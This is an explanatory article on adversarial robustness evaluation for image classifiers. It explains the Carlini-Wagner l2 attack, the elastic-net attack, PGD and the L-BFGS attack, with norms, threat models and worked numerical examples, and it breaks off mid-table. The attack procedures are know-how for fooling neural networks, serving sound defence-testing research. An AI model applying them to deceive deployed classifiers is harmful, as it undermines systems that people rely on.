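# The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack and the elastic-net l1 attack as unbounded attacks in robustness evaluation

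## What does a test of adversarial robustness measure?

The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack and the elastic-net attack (EAD) are algorithms that search for the smallest change to an image that will make a neural network misclassify it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, and EAD followed in 2017 as a variant that measures the size of the change differently. Researchers use both mainly to test defences, which are networks built or trained so that small changes to an input do not alter the answer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to such tests by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, lists both attacks among its recommended starting points. Neither attack limits the size of the change, but a robustness claim normally covers only changes up to a stated size, so the results need some interpretation before they can be used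 to assess the claim.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. The numbers are pixel intensities, usually scaled to between 0 and 1, and a colour image has three per pixel. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and larger photographs, which researchers often crop to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

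From this list the network computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax then rescales them into values that sum to 1 and that people read as probabilities, but it leaves their order alone, so the predicted label is simply the class with the largest logit. For an image x with true label y, write z_k(x) for the logit of class k. The margin is

m(x) = z_y(x) − max z_k(x), the maximum running over all classes k other than y.

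If a photograph of a cat gets a logit of 4.1 for "cat", 3.3 for "dog" and less for everything else, its margin is 0.8. The classifier is correct when the margin is positive, so an attacker has to push it below zero to cause an error.

An adversarial example is an input x′ = x + δ that an attacker has altered by a perturbation δ so that the model misclassifies it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the wrong label the attacker chose in advance. An attacker can build an untargeted attack from targeted ones by trying every wrong class and keeping the result closest to x. Carlini and Wagner regard a direct untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate shortcut. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to try both targeted and untargeted attacks. Lowering the score of the right class and raising the score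 of a particular wrong one are different optimisation problems, so a search that stalls on one may succeed on the other.

### The size of a perturbation

Four measures of size are common, all written as norms:

- The l0 norm counts the entries of δ that are not zero. (For colour images some researchers count changed pixels instead of changed entries.)
- The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.
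- The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The l∞ norm is the largest single change.

Take three grey pixels and the perturbation δ = (0.02, −0.03, 0.06). Then

l1: 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.11

l2: √(0.0004 + 0.0009 + 0.0036) = √0.0049 = 0.07

l∞: max(0.02, 0.03, 0.06) = 0.06

If the whole change of 0.11 instead goes into one pixel and the other two stay the same, the l1 norm stays at 0.11, but the l2 and l∞ norms both rise to 0.11. So an attacker with an l1 budget can concentrate the change without using more of the budget, while an attacker with an l∞ budget does best to spread it, since altering more pixels by the same amount doesn't raise the l∞ norm. None of these norms matches human perception closely. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best and use l0, l2 and l∞ because earlier work did.

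### The threat model

A claim that a network is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that a threat model makes the claim falsifiable. Without one, the claim either can't be refuted or is trivial to refute, because an attacker free to do anything can replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog.

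Robustness tests usually assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's architecture, its parameters and the details of any defence. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, which show how each logit responds to a small change in each pixel. The Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD both depend on gradients. The assumption deliberately favours the attacker, much as cryptographers have long assumed that an opponent knows the algorithm. A network that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, but the reverse is not guaranteed.

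Most work on images limits the attacker's perturbation δ to a norm ball of radius ε, the set of all perturbations with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in the chosen norm. The altered image must also be valid, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. This requirement is called the box constraint.

The radius is small so that the true label survives the change. A cat with faint noise over it is still a cat, so a network that answers "dog" is wrong, but a cat painted over to look like a dog would not test the network's robustness. This assumption can be partly checked, because if two images with different labels lay within 2ε of each other, their balls would overlap and no classifier could be right throughout both. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that this does not happen in real image datasets at the usual radii, apart from a handful of very noisy examples. In SVHN, a collection of house-number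 photographs, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.094 apart in the l∞ norm once three bad examples out of 73,257 are removed. That is about three times the usual radius of 0.031. A perfectly robust classifier could therefore exist for those images, though this does not show that a person would give every point in a ball the original label.

Norm balls also capture only a narrow range of what real attackers do. Someone disguising malware, for example, needs the program to keep working but has no reason to keep the change small. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the norm-bounded threat model as a test of a necessary condition, because a network that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

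### Robust accuracy and smallest distance

Given a threat model, an evaluation may try to estimate either of two quantities. One is robust accuracy at radius ε, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. For N test images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, and with C(x) for the label the network outputs,

R(ε) = (1/N) · #{ i : C(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every valid δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

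where # counts the images that meet the condition and a valid δ is one that respects the box constraint. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy on unaltered images, or clean accuracy.

The other quantity belongs to a single image. It is the smallest distance to a misclassified input:

d(x, y) = min { ‖δ‖ : C(x + δ) ≠ y, δ valid }

Because the definition above uses the true label, an image that the network already misclassifies has distance 0. The literature has several names for this distance, such as minimum distortion, input margin and robustness radius, and their definitions differ slightly. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017), the robustness radius is the distance to an input with a different *predicted* label, so a misclassified image can still have a large radius. The paper therefore uses a separate term, astuteness, for the share of images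 that are both correctly classified and robust.

The distances contain everything that robust accuracy does. An image withstands all perturbations of size up to ε exactly when the smallest perturbation that breaks it is larger than ε. Hence

R(ε) = (1/N) · #{ i : d(xᵢ, yᵢ) > ε }

and this holds for every ε at once. Suppose five images have smallest l2 distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. Clean accuracy is 80 percent, since four of the distances exceed zero. Robust accuracy is 60 percent at radius 0.25, 40 percent at 0.5 and 20 percent at 1. Going the other way loses information: a report of 40 percent at radius 0.5 leaves open whether the two surviving images would break at 0.51 or at 5. The median distance, here 0.4, is a common summary, and Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, read it as the radius at which half of the attacks succeed.

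The two ways of measuring robust accuracy also agree fairly well in practice. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) used FAB, an attack with no limit on perturbation size, to estimate the smallest l∞ distance for all 10,000 test images on a range of networks. It then compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had a distance above 8/255 with the robust accuracy that AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, gave at the same radius. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. The comparison is not fully independent because AutoAttack includes a version of FAB, but its other three attacks work quite differently.

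### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The formulas define both quantities exactly, but nobody can compute them exactly for a network of practical size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the main public leaderboard of robust networks, that computing robust accuracy over a norm ball is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Sampling a few hundred random perturbations gives a decent estimate of how a network copes with noise on average, but it can miss the worst case, which may occupy a tiny region of a space with thousands of dimensions.

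So evaluators run attacks. If an attack makes the network classify the cat as a dog with a perturbation of l2 size 0.4, then the smallest perturbation that changes the label has size at most 0.4, and the network is not robust on this image at radius 0.5. Anyone can confirm this by feeding the altered image to the network. But if the attack fails, either no such perturbation exists or the search missed it, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

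For every image, the distance d̂ that an attack reports is at least the true smallest distance d. Substituting d̂ for d in the formula for robust accuracy therefore gives a number at least as large as the true robust accuracy. Attacks thus provide upper bounds on robustness, and a weak attack provides a loose bound. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, add that one adversarial example cannot refute a reported robust accuracy, because the figure already allows for some failures. A better attack that breaks many of the images counted as safe does undermine the figure.

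The Carlini-Wagner attack became known through a case of this kind. Defensive distillation trains a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier network instead of on the original labels. It cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95 percent to 0.5 percent, so distilled networks looked nearly immune. Carlini and Wagner then built three new attacks, one each for l0, l2 and l∞, which found adversarial examples for every image they tried, on both distilled and ordinary networks. The old attacks had failed because of their own weaknesses, even though adversarial examples existed.

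Certified methods prove for a given image that no perturbation in the ball changes the label, so the share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network whose robust accuracy at an l∞ radius of 8/255 must lie between 35.84 percent (certified) and 36.69 percent (under attack). Its teacher network scored 41.99 percent under attack but had almost no certified accuracy.

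### The usual radii

By convention most evaluations use the same few radii. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, give them as follows:

| Dataset | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.5 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 40 | 3.0 | 4/255 |

The fractions have a denominator of 255 because computers store each colour value in an image as a whole number from 0 to 255. A radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8.

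The three balls for a dataset overlap, but none contains another. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 has an l2 norm of about 1.74 and an l1 norm of about 96, far outside the other two balls. A change of 0.5 to a single colour value just fits the l2 ball and uses little of the l1 budget, but it is about sixteen times the l∞ radius. Robustness in one norm may therefore be weak evidence of robustness in another. When Scionis and colleagues tested networks with AutoAttack, one that its developers had trained against l∞ perturbations kept 66.5 percent robust accuracy at the l∞ radius and 64.2 percent at the l2 radius, but only 9.1 percent at the l1 radius. Another, trained against l1 perturbations, scored 35.5 percent at the l∞ radius, 62.2 percent at the l2 radius and 52.0 percent at the l1 radius.

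*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the AutoAttack results for 186 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard, which give a sense of what counts as a good score. The 98 CIFAR-10 networks tested at an l∞ radius of 8/255 have an average robust accuracy of 53.44 percent. The best of them has a robust accuracy of 75.28 percent and classifies 93.6 percent of clean images correctly. On ImageNet at 4/255, the average robust accuracy of 30 networks is 46.69 percent. These are all results of attacks, so a stronger attack could still lower them.

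## How do unbounded attacks differ from attacks inside a norm ball?

An attacker wants a small perturbation that makes the network misclassify an image, but larger perturbations make errors easier to cause. Cinà and colleagues therefore write the search for an adversarial example as one problem with two objectives, a loss and the size of the perturbation. A bounded attack limits the size and searches within that limit for the perturbation that causes the worst error, while an unbounded attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

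### The two optimisation problems

A bounded attack tries to solve

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, δ valid

Here L is a loss, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the true label.

An unbounded attack tries to solve

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y, δ valid

The solution has size d(x, y), the smallest distance to a misclassified input. The radius ε does not appear in this problem, so the evaluator has to compare the size of the result with ε after the attack finishes.

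Cinà and colleagues call bounded attacks "FixedBudget" and unbounded attacks "MinNorm". The most common name for unbounded attacks is probably "minimum-norm attacks".

### A linear example

Take an image with only two pixels, both at 0.5, and a linear classifier with two classes whose margin is

m(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5

The margin of this image is 1.5 + 2 − 2.5 = 1. A perturbation changes it to 1 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, so the attacker has to darken the pixels until the margin has fallen by 1. The cheapest way to do so depends on the norm:

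- In l1, only the total change counts, so all of it should go into the second pixel, which has the larger weight. The smallest perturbation is (0, −0.25), with size 0.25.
- In l∞, only the largest change counts, so both pixels should move equally. The smallest perturbation is (−1/7, −1/7), with size 1/7, or about 0.143.
- In l2, the best direction is along the weights. The smallest perturbation is (−0.12, −0.16), with size 0.2.

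In each case the distance is the margin divided by a norm of the weights (3, 4). The divisor is their largest entry, 4, for l1 perturbations, their Euclidean length, 5, for l2, and their sum, 7, for l∞. Mathematicians call this the dual norm, and Hölder's inequality guarantees that no smaller perturbation would do. (Strictly, these perturbations bring the margin to exactly zero, which is a tie, and the attacker needs a hair more.)

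A neural network often behaves roughly like a linear function very close to an image, with the gradient of the margin in place of the weights, so the same division gives a rough estimate of the distance. Scionis and colleagues use an estimate of this type to choose the first radius in an unbounded attack. The attack then shrinks the radius after each success and enlarges it after each failure.

Now suppose an evaluator attacks the two-pixel image at l2 radius 0.15 and again at 0.25. With two classes, cross-entropy equals log(1 + e^(−m)), so raising the loss and lowering the margin are the same thing. A perfect attack of each kind would return the following:

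| | Bounded, ε = 0.15 | Bounded, ε = 0.25 | Unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | (−0.09, −0.12) | (−0.15, −0.20) | (−0.12, −0.16) |
| l2 size | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Margin afterwards | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Outcome | still correct | misclassified | at the boundary |

The bounded attack uses the full radius both times. It fails at 0.15 and goes well past the decision boundary at 0.25. The unbounded attack returns the same perturbation, of size 0.20, whatever the radius. The evaluator counts it as a failure at 0.15, because it exceeds the radius, and as a success at 0.25.

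### Projected gradient descent

The standard bounded attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to test networks and to train more robust ones. The name comes from descent on the negative of the loss, which means that the attack climbs the loss itself. It works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting perturbation inside the norm ball. (The simplest version starts at zero.)
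2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and take a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. If the step has left the ball, project the perturbation back to the nearest point of the ball, and keep the pixels between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the label changes or the allotted steps run out.
5. Restart from another random point if the attack has failed.

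The direction that raises the loss fastest depends on how one measures the length of a step, so each norm has its own version of steps 2 and 3. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, set them out for three norms, with g for the gradient:

| Norm | Gradient step | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ | move every entry by α, up or down according to the sign of g | cut every entry of δ off at −ε and ε |
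| l2 | move by α · g/‖g‖₂ | if δ is too long, scale it down to length ε |
| l1 | move only the entry with the largest gradient, by α | shrink all entries by a common amount, stopping at zero |

In the two-pixel example, using the l2 norm and starting from zero with α = 0.1, the first step gives a perturbation of (−0.06, −0.08) and a margin of 0.5. The second gives (−0.12, −0.16) and a margin of 0. If the radius is 0.25, the third step overshoots to length 0.3, and projection brings the perturbation back to (−0.15, −0.20), where the margin is −0.25. If the radius is 0.15, the second step overshoots, projection brings the perturbation back to (−0.09, −0.12), and every later step ends at the same place.

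For projection onto the l1 ball, *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives a method called soft-thresholding. It subtracts the same amount from the absolute value of every entry, and sets an entry to zero if the subtraction would make that value negative. The amount is whatever makes the result's l1 norm equal the radius. With a radius of 0.3, for example, (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.2, −0.1, 0).

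Changing one entry at a time is also slow on an image with thousands of entries, so Maini and colleagues divide each l1 step among a random number of entries, between 5 and 20. They also exclude any pixel already at its limit, since the attack could otherwise get stuck trying to push the same pixel past 0 or 1.

The box constraint causes another difficulty, because projecting onto the l1 ball and then clipping the pixels to valid values can leave much of the budget unused. Suppose that the first pixel can rise by only 0.1, the radius is 0.5, and a step has brought the perturbation to (0.8, 0.5). Projection gives (0.4, 0.1) and clipping gives (0.1, 0.1), which uses only 0.2 of the 0.5 budget. The nearest point that satisfies both constraints is (0.1, 0.4), which uses all of it. In simulations in *Mind the box* (2021), projecting and then clipping ended far inside the ball when a step changed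 fewer than 50 entries. An exact projection onto both constraints made an existing l1 attack stronger. The problem does not arise for l∞, because both constraints limit each pixel separately.

Restarts help because the loss of a network has many local maxima, and one run finds only one of them. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but with very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Restarts still lowered robust accuracy. On a robust network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one run of 40 steps at an l∞ radius of 0.3 left 93.2 percent of images correctly classified. One run of 100 steps left 91.8 percent, 20 runs of 40 steps left 90.4 percent, and 20 runs of 100 steps left 89.3 percent. These differences are compatible with similar losses because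 a small rise in the loss can change the predicted label of an image near the decision boundary.

### The minimum-size problem and L-BFGS

Unbounded attacks are older than PGD. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest l2 perturbation that would make a network output a chosen wrong label t, with every pixel between 0 and 1. This is a targeted version of the minimum-size problem. They considered it too hard to solve exactly, so they approximated the solution with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine that can handle limits on each variable. The attack is now also called L-BFGS.

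The difficulty lies in the constraint. PGD can project onto a norm ball because the ball has a simple, known shape. The set of images that a network labels "dog" has no simple shape, and nobody has a formula for the nearest point in it. Nor does the label itself give any guidance, since it stays constant under almost every small change and then jumps. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner, who restate the method with a squared norm, the new problem is

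minimise c · ‖δ‖₂² + L(x + δ, t) subject to δ valid

The loss now refers to the target label, so it falls as the network moves towards "dog". It changes smoothly and has a useful gradient almost everywhere. The constant c sets how heavily the objective penalizes the perturbation's size. If c is too high, the perturbation is small but doesn't change the label. If c is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attack therefore solves the problem repeatedly, adjusting c between runs, for instance by binary search.

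The two-pixel example shows the search at work. The target is the other class, and the loss is log(1 + e^m). Solving the weighted problem for three values of c gives:

| c | l2 size | Margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.143 | 0.29 | still correct |
| 2 | 0.372 | −0.86 | misclassified |
| 6 | 0.206 | −0.03 | misclassified |

The third value is the midpoint of the first two, and it comes within 0.006 of the true distance. Further halving leads to c = 6.25 and a size of 0.2. Szegedy and colleagues point out that this kind of search is exact when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), as it is here. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the search gives only an approximation.

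The L-BFGS attack was strong enough to show how fragile networks were. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers, perturbations with an average root-mean-square change of 0.058 per pixel, or an l2 size of about 1.6, reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Considerably larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors on the same network. The Carlini-Wagner attack also minimizes a weighted sum of perturbation size and loss, and searches over the weight c, but it uses a different loss. The elastic-net attack (EAD) adds an l1 term to the perturbation size.

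### Why real attacks disagree

Exact solutions to the two problems would always give the same answer about whether an image is robust at a given radius, because the lowest margin in the ball is negative exactly when the ball contains a misclassified input.

This argument assumes that the bounded attack minimises the margin, which differs slightly from maximising cross-entropy when there are three or more classes. Suppose one point in the ball gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each, while another gives the true class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.50. Only the second point is misclassified, but the first has the higher cross-entropy (0.92 against 0.80), so a perfect maximiser of cross-entropy would choose the first and miss the adversarial example.

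PGD computes its gradient without accounting for the projection that follows. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, argue that the gradient may therefore keep pushing towards a point outside the ball while a successful perturbation inside it lies in another direction. Their attack can leave the ball during the search but incurs a growing penalty for doing so. In targeted l∞ tests, it found on average 0.3 to 1.3 percent more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, when both used the same loss. It also took 11 to 19 percent less time. This modest gain shows that projection made Auto-PGD miss some adversarial examples.

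PGD can also get stuck when its step size is fixed. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that when the attack fails on an image, the perturbation often cycles through the same few points on the surface of the l∞ ball. This can happen when the nearest adversarial example lies just outside the ball. Once the attack returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same steps, so more steps won't help, although a restart might.

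When an unbounded attack fails, it usually still finds a misclassified input, but that input may be much farther away than the nearest one. If the search in the two-pixel example had stopped after c = 2, it would have reported a distance of 0.372. At radius 0.25 the evaluator would have counted the image as robust, although a perturbation of size 0.2 is enough to get it misclassified. PGD with the same radius would have found an error in three steps. An unbounded attack can also settle in a poor local minimum, and restarts can help here too. FAB, introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), places each new start at half the distance of the best adversarial example found so far.

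Neither kind of attack is inherently stronger. A bounded attack uses all its computation to search within one radius, which is an advantage if that is the only radius of interest. An unbounded attack can pass through regions outside the ball on its way to a small perturbation, so it may reach points that PGD does not.

### The cost and information of one run

Researchers usually measure an attack's computation in passes through the network. A PGD step needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Doldo and colleagues note that the common recommendation is at least 1,000 steps per image, but few successful attacks need close to that many. On an undefended ImageNet network at an l∞ radius of 4/255, the median successful attack took three steps. Most of the computation goes to images on which the attack fails, because it runs all its steps on them.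 Stopping as soon as a perturbation recurs cut the number of steps by up to 96 percent without changing the measured robust accuracy.

An unbounded attack must continue after its first success to find a smaller perturbation. The search over c multiplies the computation further. According to Cinà and colleagues, most implementations of the Carlini-Wagner attack use 10,000 steps by default, over several runs with different values of c. They had to reduce this to meet a limit of 2,000 passes per image.

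The extra computation provides more information. A bounded run shows only whether the attack succeeds at one radius. Success there means that success is also possible at every larger radius, but a failure doesn't show how close the attack came, except in special cases such as the linear one, where dividing the remaining margin of 0.25 by 5 gives the additional radius needed, 0.05. An unbounded run gives a distance for each image, and these distances together give a whole robustness curve.

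Bounded attacks can produce distances too, if the evaluator runs them at different radii and searches for the smallest radius at which they succeed. Cinà and colleagues did this for Auto-PGD. On ImageNet with l1 perturbations, it scored slightly better than PDPGD, an unbounded attack, but took about three times as long, partly because of the search. AutoAttack doesn't output distances, so to get a curve for each network, Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten radii and join the results with straight lines.

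A bounded attack that keeps increasing the loss often returns an image far past the decision boundary, while a good unbounded attack returns one just across it. A small change to the image is therefore more likely to undo the unbounded attack. Lin and colleagues found that rounding pixels to values an image file can store could make even some of PGD's adversarial examples fail.

### Unbounded and unrestricted

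The term "unrestricted adversarial example" usually covers more than the output of an unbounded attack. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) defines it as any image on which the classifier disagrees with human judgement. The image need not resemble any existing photograph, and a generative model can create it from scratch. Ordinary adversarial examples, which lie within a small distance of a test image, are a subset. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest on similar terms, in which attackers could rotate an image, alter its pixels or try many inputs until one fooled the model.

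The term "unrestricted adversarial example" has since been used more loosely. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such images on people, criticises imprecise definitions and adopts one in which the attacker starts from an original image but can change it without a norm limit. This is closer to "unbounded", but the Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD still measure the change with a norm and try to make it small. They also don't check whether a person would still give the image its original label. If the smallest perturbation they find is very large, a person might not, and the image would then not count as an unrestricted adversarial example either.

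Both attacks also satisfy the box constraint, which can increase the distance. If the second pixel in the linear example were at 0.1 instead of 0.5, with the margin still at 1, it could fall by only 0.1. The first pixel would then have to fall by 0.2 to make up the rest, and the smallest l2 perturbation would grow from 0.2 to about 0.224. But the box is a very weak limit on perturbation size. As Mądry and colleagues observe, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover the label.

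## How does the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack work?

The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack follows the basic plan of the L-BFGS attack but differs in its loss, its optimiser and how it keeps pixels valid. Carlini and Wagner chose most of these details by trying several options for each and comparing the resulting perturbations. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Oliveira and colleagues (2019) still called it the most effective white-box l2 attack in the literature, though a slow one.

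### The objective

To make the network give an image x a chosen wrong label t, the attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) subject to δ valid

with the loss

f(x′) = max( max z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ ), the inner maximum running over all classes i other than t.

The term ‖δ‖₂² is the squared l2 size of the perturbation. Squaring doesn't change which perturbation is smallest, and it helps the optimiser because the gradient of the square, 2δ, shrinks smoothly to zero at the original image.

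The loss f is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. If a photograph of a cat has logits of 4.1 for "cat" and 3.3 for "dog", and the target is "dog", then f is 0.8. It falls as the gap between the two logits narrows and reaches zero when they are equal. With κ = 0, f stays at zero when the "dog" logit is higher, so the attack can then reduce the objective only by shrinking the perturbation, and it settles at the decision boundary.

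Carlini and Wagner call κ the confidence. With κ = 2, the loss keeps falling until the logit for "dog" is 2 higher than that of every other class, so the attack goes well past the decision boundary.

The constant c sets the weight of the loss. In the L-BFGS objective, c multiplied the size of the perturbation instead, so raising c had the opposite effect. If c is too low, the label doesn't change, and if c is too high, the perturbation may be larger than necessary.

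An untargeted version changes only the loss, to max(m(x′), −κ), where m is the margin. This loss falls as the highest wrong-class score approaches the true class's score, whichever class that is. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) use this form in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. Carlini and Wagner's own experiments used only targeted attacks.

### The two-pixel example

In the linear example the margin of the original image was 1, and the shortest way to the decision boundary was in the direction (−0.6, −0.8). Moving a distance s in that direction lowers the margin to 1 − 5s. With κ = 0, the objective along this line is

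s² + c · max(1 − 5s, 0)

Before the boundary, its slope is 2s − 5c. The size term pulls the attack back towards the original image with strength 2s, while the loss pushes it forward with strength 5c, and the two balance at s = 2.5c. If c is below 0.08, this point lies short of the boundary and the attack fails. With c = 0.04, for example, it stops at s = 0.1, where the margin is still 0.5. If c is 0.08 or more, the push wins all the way to s = 0.2. There the loss becomes flat, the push disappears, and the attack stops at exactly the true distance. (This is again a tie. In practice the optimiser lands slightly to either side, and the attack keeps the closest point that the network really misclassifies.)

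Every c above the threshold gives the same answer here, but with cross-entropy the answer depends on c. With the loss log(1 + e^(1−5s)), only c = 0.16 puts the minimum at s = 0.2. At c = 1 the minimum is at s = 0.485, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the error becomes more confident, even after the label has changed.

If κ is 0.5, the loss becomes max(1 − 5s, −0.5), which is flat only from s = 0.3. For any c of at least 0.12, the attack stops at s = 0.3. An evaluator testing at radius 0.25 would then count the image as robust, although a perturbation of size 0.2 is enough.

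The attack might even find a suitable perturbation and reject it. With c = 0.1, it stops at s = 0.25, where the margin is −0.25 and the network misclassifies the input. But Carlini's code, *l2_attack.py* (2016), accepts a result only if the wrong class leads by κ, so it would count this run as a failure and try a higher c. For tests at a fixed radius, κ should therefore be 0, which is the code's default and the value Carlini and Wagner used to measure distances.

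### The search for c

For a neural network, the threshold for c is not known in advance. Carlini and Wagner found that the best choice is often the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. In 70 percent of cases, this c gave a perturbation within 5 percent of the best one found with any c, and in 98 percent of cases it was within 30 percent. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. This differs from the linear example because the boundary of a neural network is curved. With a large c, the first steps follow the direction in which the loss falls fastest and put little weight on distance, so the attack may reach a part of the boundary that is farther away.

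Carlini's code starts with c = 0.001 and multiplies it by 10 until the attack succeeds. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the highest c that failed and the lowest that succeeded. By default it tries nine values. In the two-pixel example they would be:

| c | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.01 | fails |
| 0.1 | succeeds |
| 0.055, 0.0775 | fails |
| 0.0888, 0.0831, 0.0803 | succeeds |
| 0.0789 | fails |

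The search approaches 0.08, and all four successful runs return a perturbation of size 0.2. The later runs are more useful on a neural network, where a lower c may lead to a closer adversarial example. The code checks the image after every step and keeps the closest success from all the runs, even if the last value of c fails.

By default, the attack runs 10,000 steps for each of the nine values of c, or 90,000 steps for one image and one target. Dbouk and Shanbhag kept the nine values and the starting value of 0.001 but ran the attack for only 50 steps. Results reported for "the C&W attack" in two papers may therefore come from searches of very different lengths.

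### Valid pixels

The optimiser also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of doing this:

- Projection cuts each pixel back to the valid range after every step, as PGD does. This can confuse an optimiser that uses information from earlier steps, because the image is no longer where the optimiser put it.
- Clipping inside the objective lets the pixel values go out of range but cuts them off before the image enters the network. A pixel that has gone far above 1 then has a gradient of zero, and the optimiser can't tell that it should come back.
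- A change of variables expresses each pixel through a new variable w that can take any value.

The published attack uses the change of variables, which is

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1. A pixel is 0.5 when w = 0, about 0.88 when w = 1 and about 0.98 when w = 2, and no value of w takes it past 1. Substituting this into the objective gives the attack in its usual form:

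minimise over w: ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

This problem has no constraints left, so any standard optimiser can work on it. But tanh flattens out at both ends, so the same small change in w moves a pixel at 0.99 only about a twenty-fifth as far as a pixel at 0.5. A perfectly black or white pixel would need an infinite w, so the code first moves it slightly inwards.

The change of variables probably isn't what makes the attack strong. On MNIST, with a random target and the loss above, the change of variables gave an average distance of 3.47, and projection gave 3.41. Clipping inside the objective was worse, at 4.11.

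### The optimiser, starting points and rounding

The attack minimises its objective with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each variable according to its recent gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good perturbations, but Adam was much faster. In 92 percent of cases, it came within 5 percent of its final result in the first 1,000 steps.

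Gradient descent can still end in a poor local minimum. Carlini and Wagner therefore describe running the attack from several random points near the original image, each no farther away than the closest adversarial example found so far. Carlini's code starts every run from the original image, so an evaluator who wants random starts has to add them.

Finally, the attack treats pixel values as continuous, although image files store only whole numbers. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the attack's average l2 distance for the easiest target was 0.17. Spread over 3,072 values, this is a root-mean-square change of 0.003 per value, less than the 0.0039 between neighbouring values in a saved file, so rounding could erase many of the changes. Carlini and Wagner rounded every image, and if this weakened the attack, they adjusted one value at a time until it worked again. This repair never failed,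 and their success rates include the rounding. The published code omits the rounding and returns the continuous values.

### Why the attack uses logits

Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses on 1,000 random MNIST cases, with 20 values of c for each and 10,000 steps for each c. The table gives the average distance and the success rate with the change of variables. The target was either a random wrong class or the hardest of the nine wrong classes.

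| Loss | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|
| f₁: cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f₂: lead of the strongest other class over the target, in probability | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f₃: smooth version of f₂ | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f₄: amount by which the target's probability falls short of 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f₅: based on the logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
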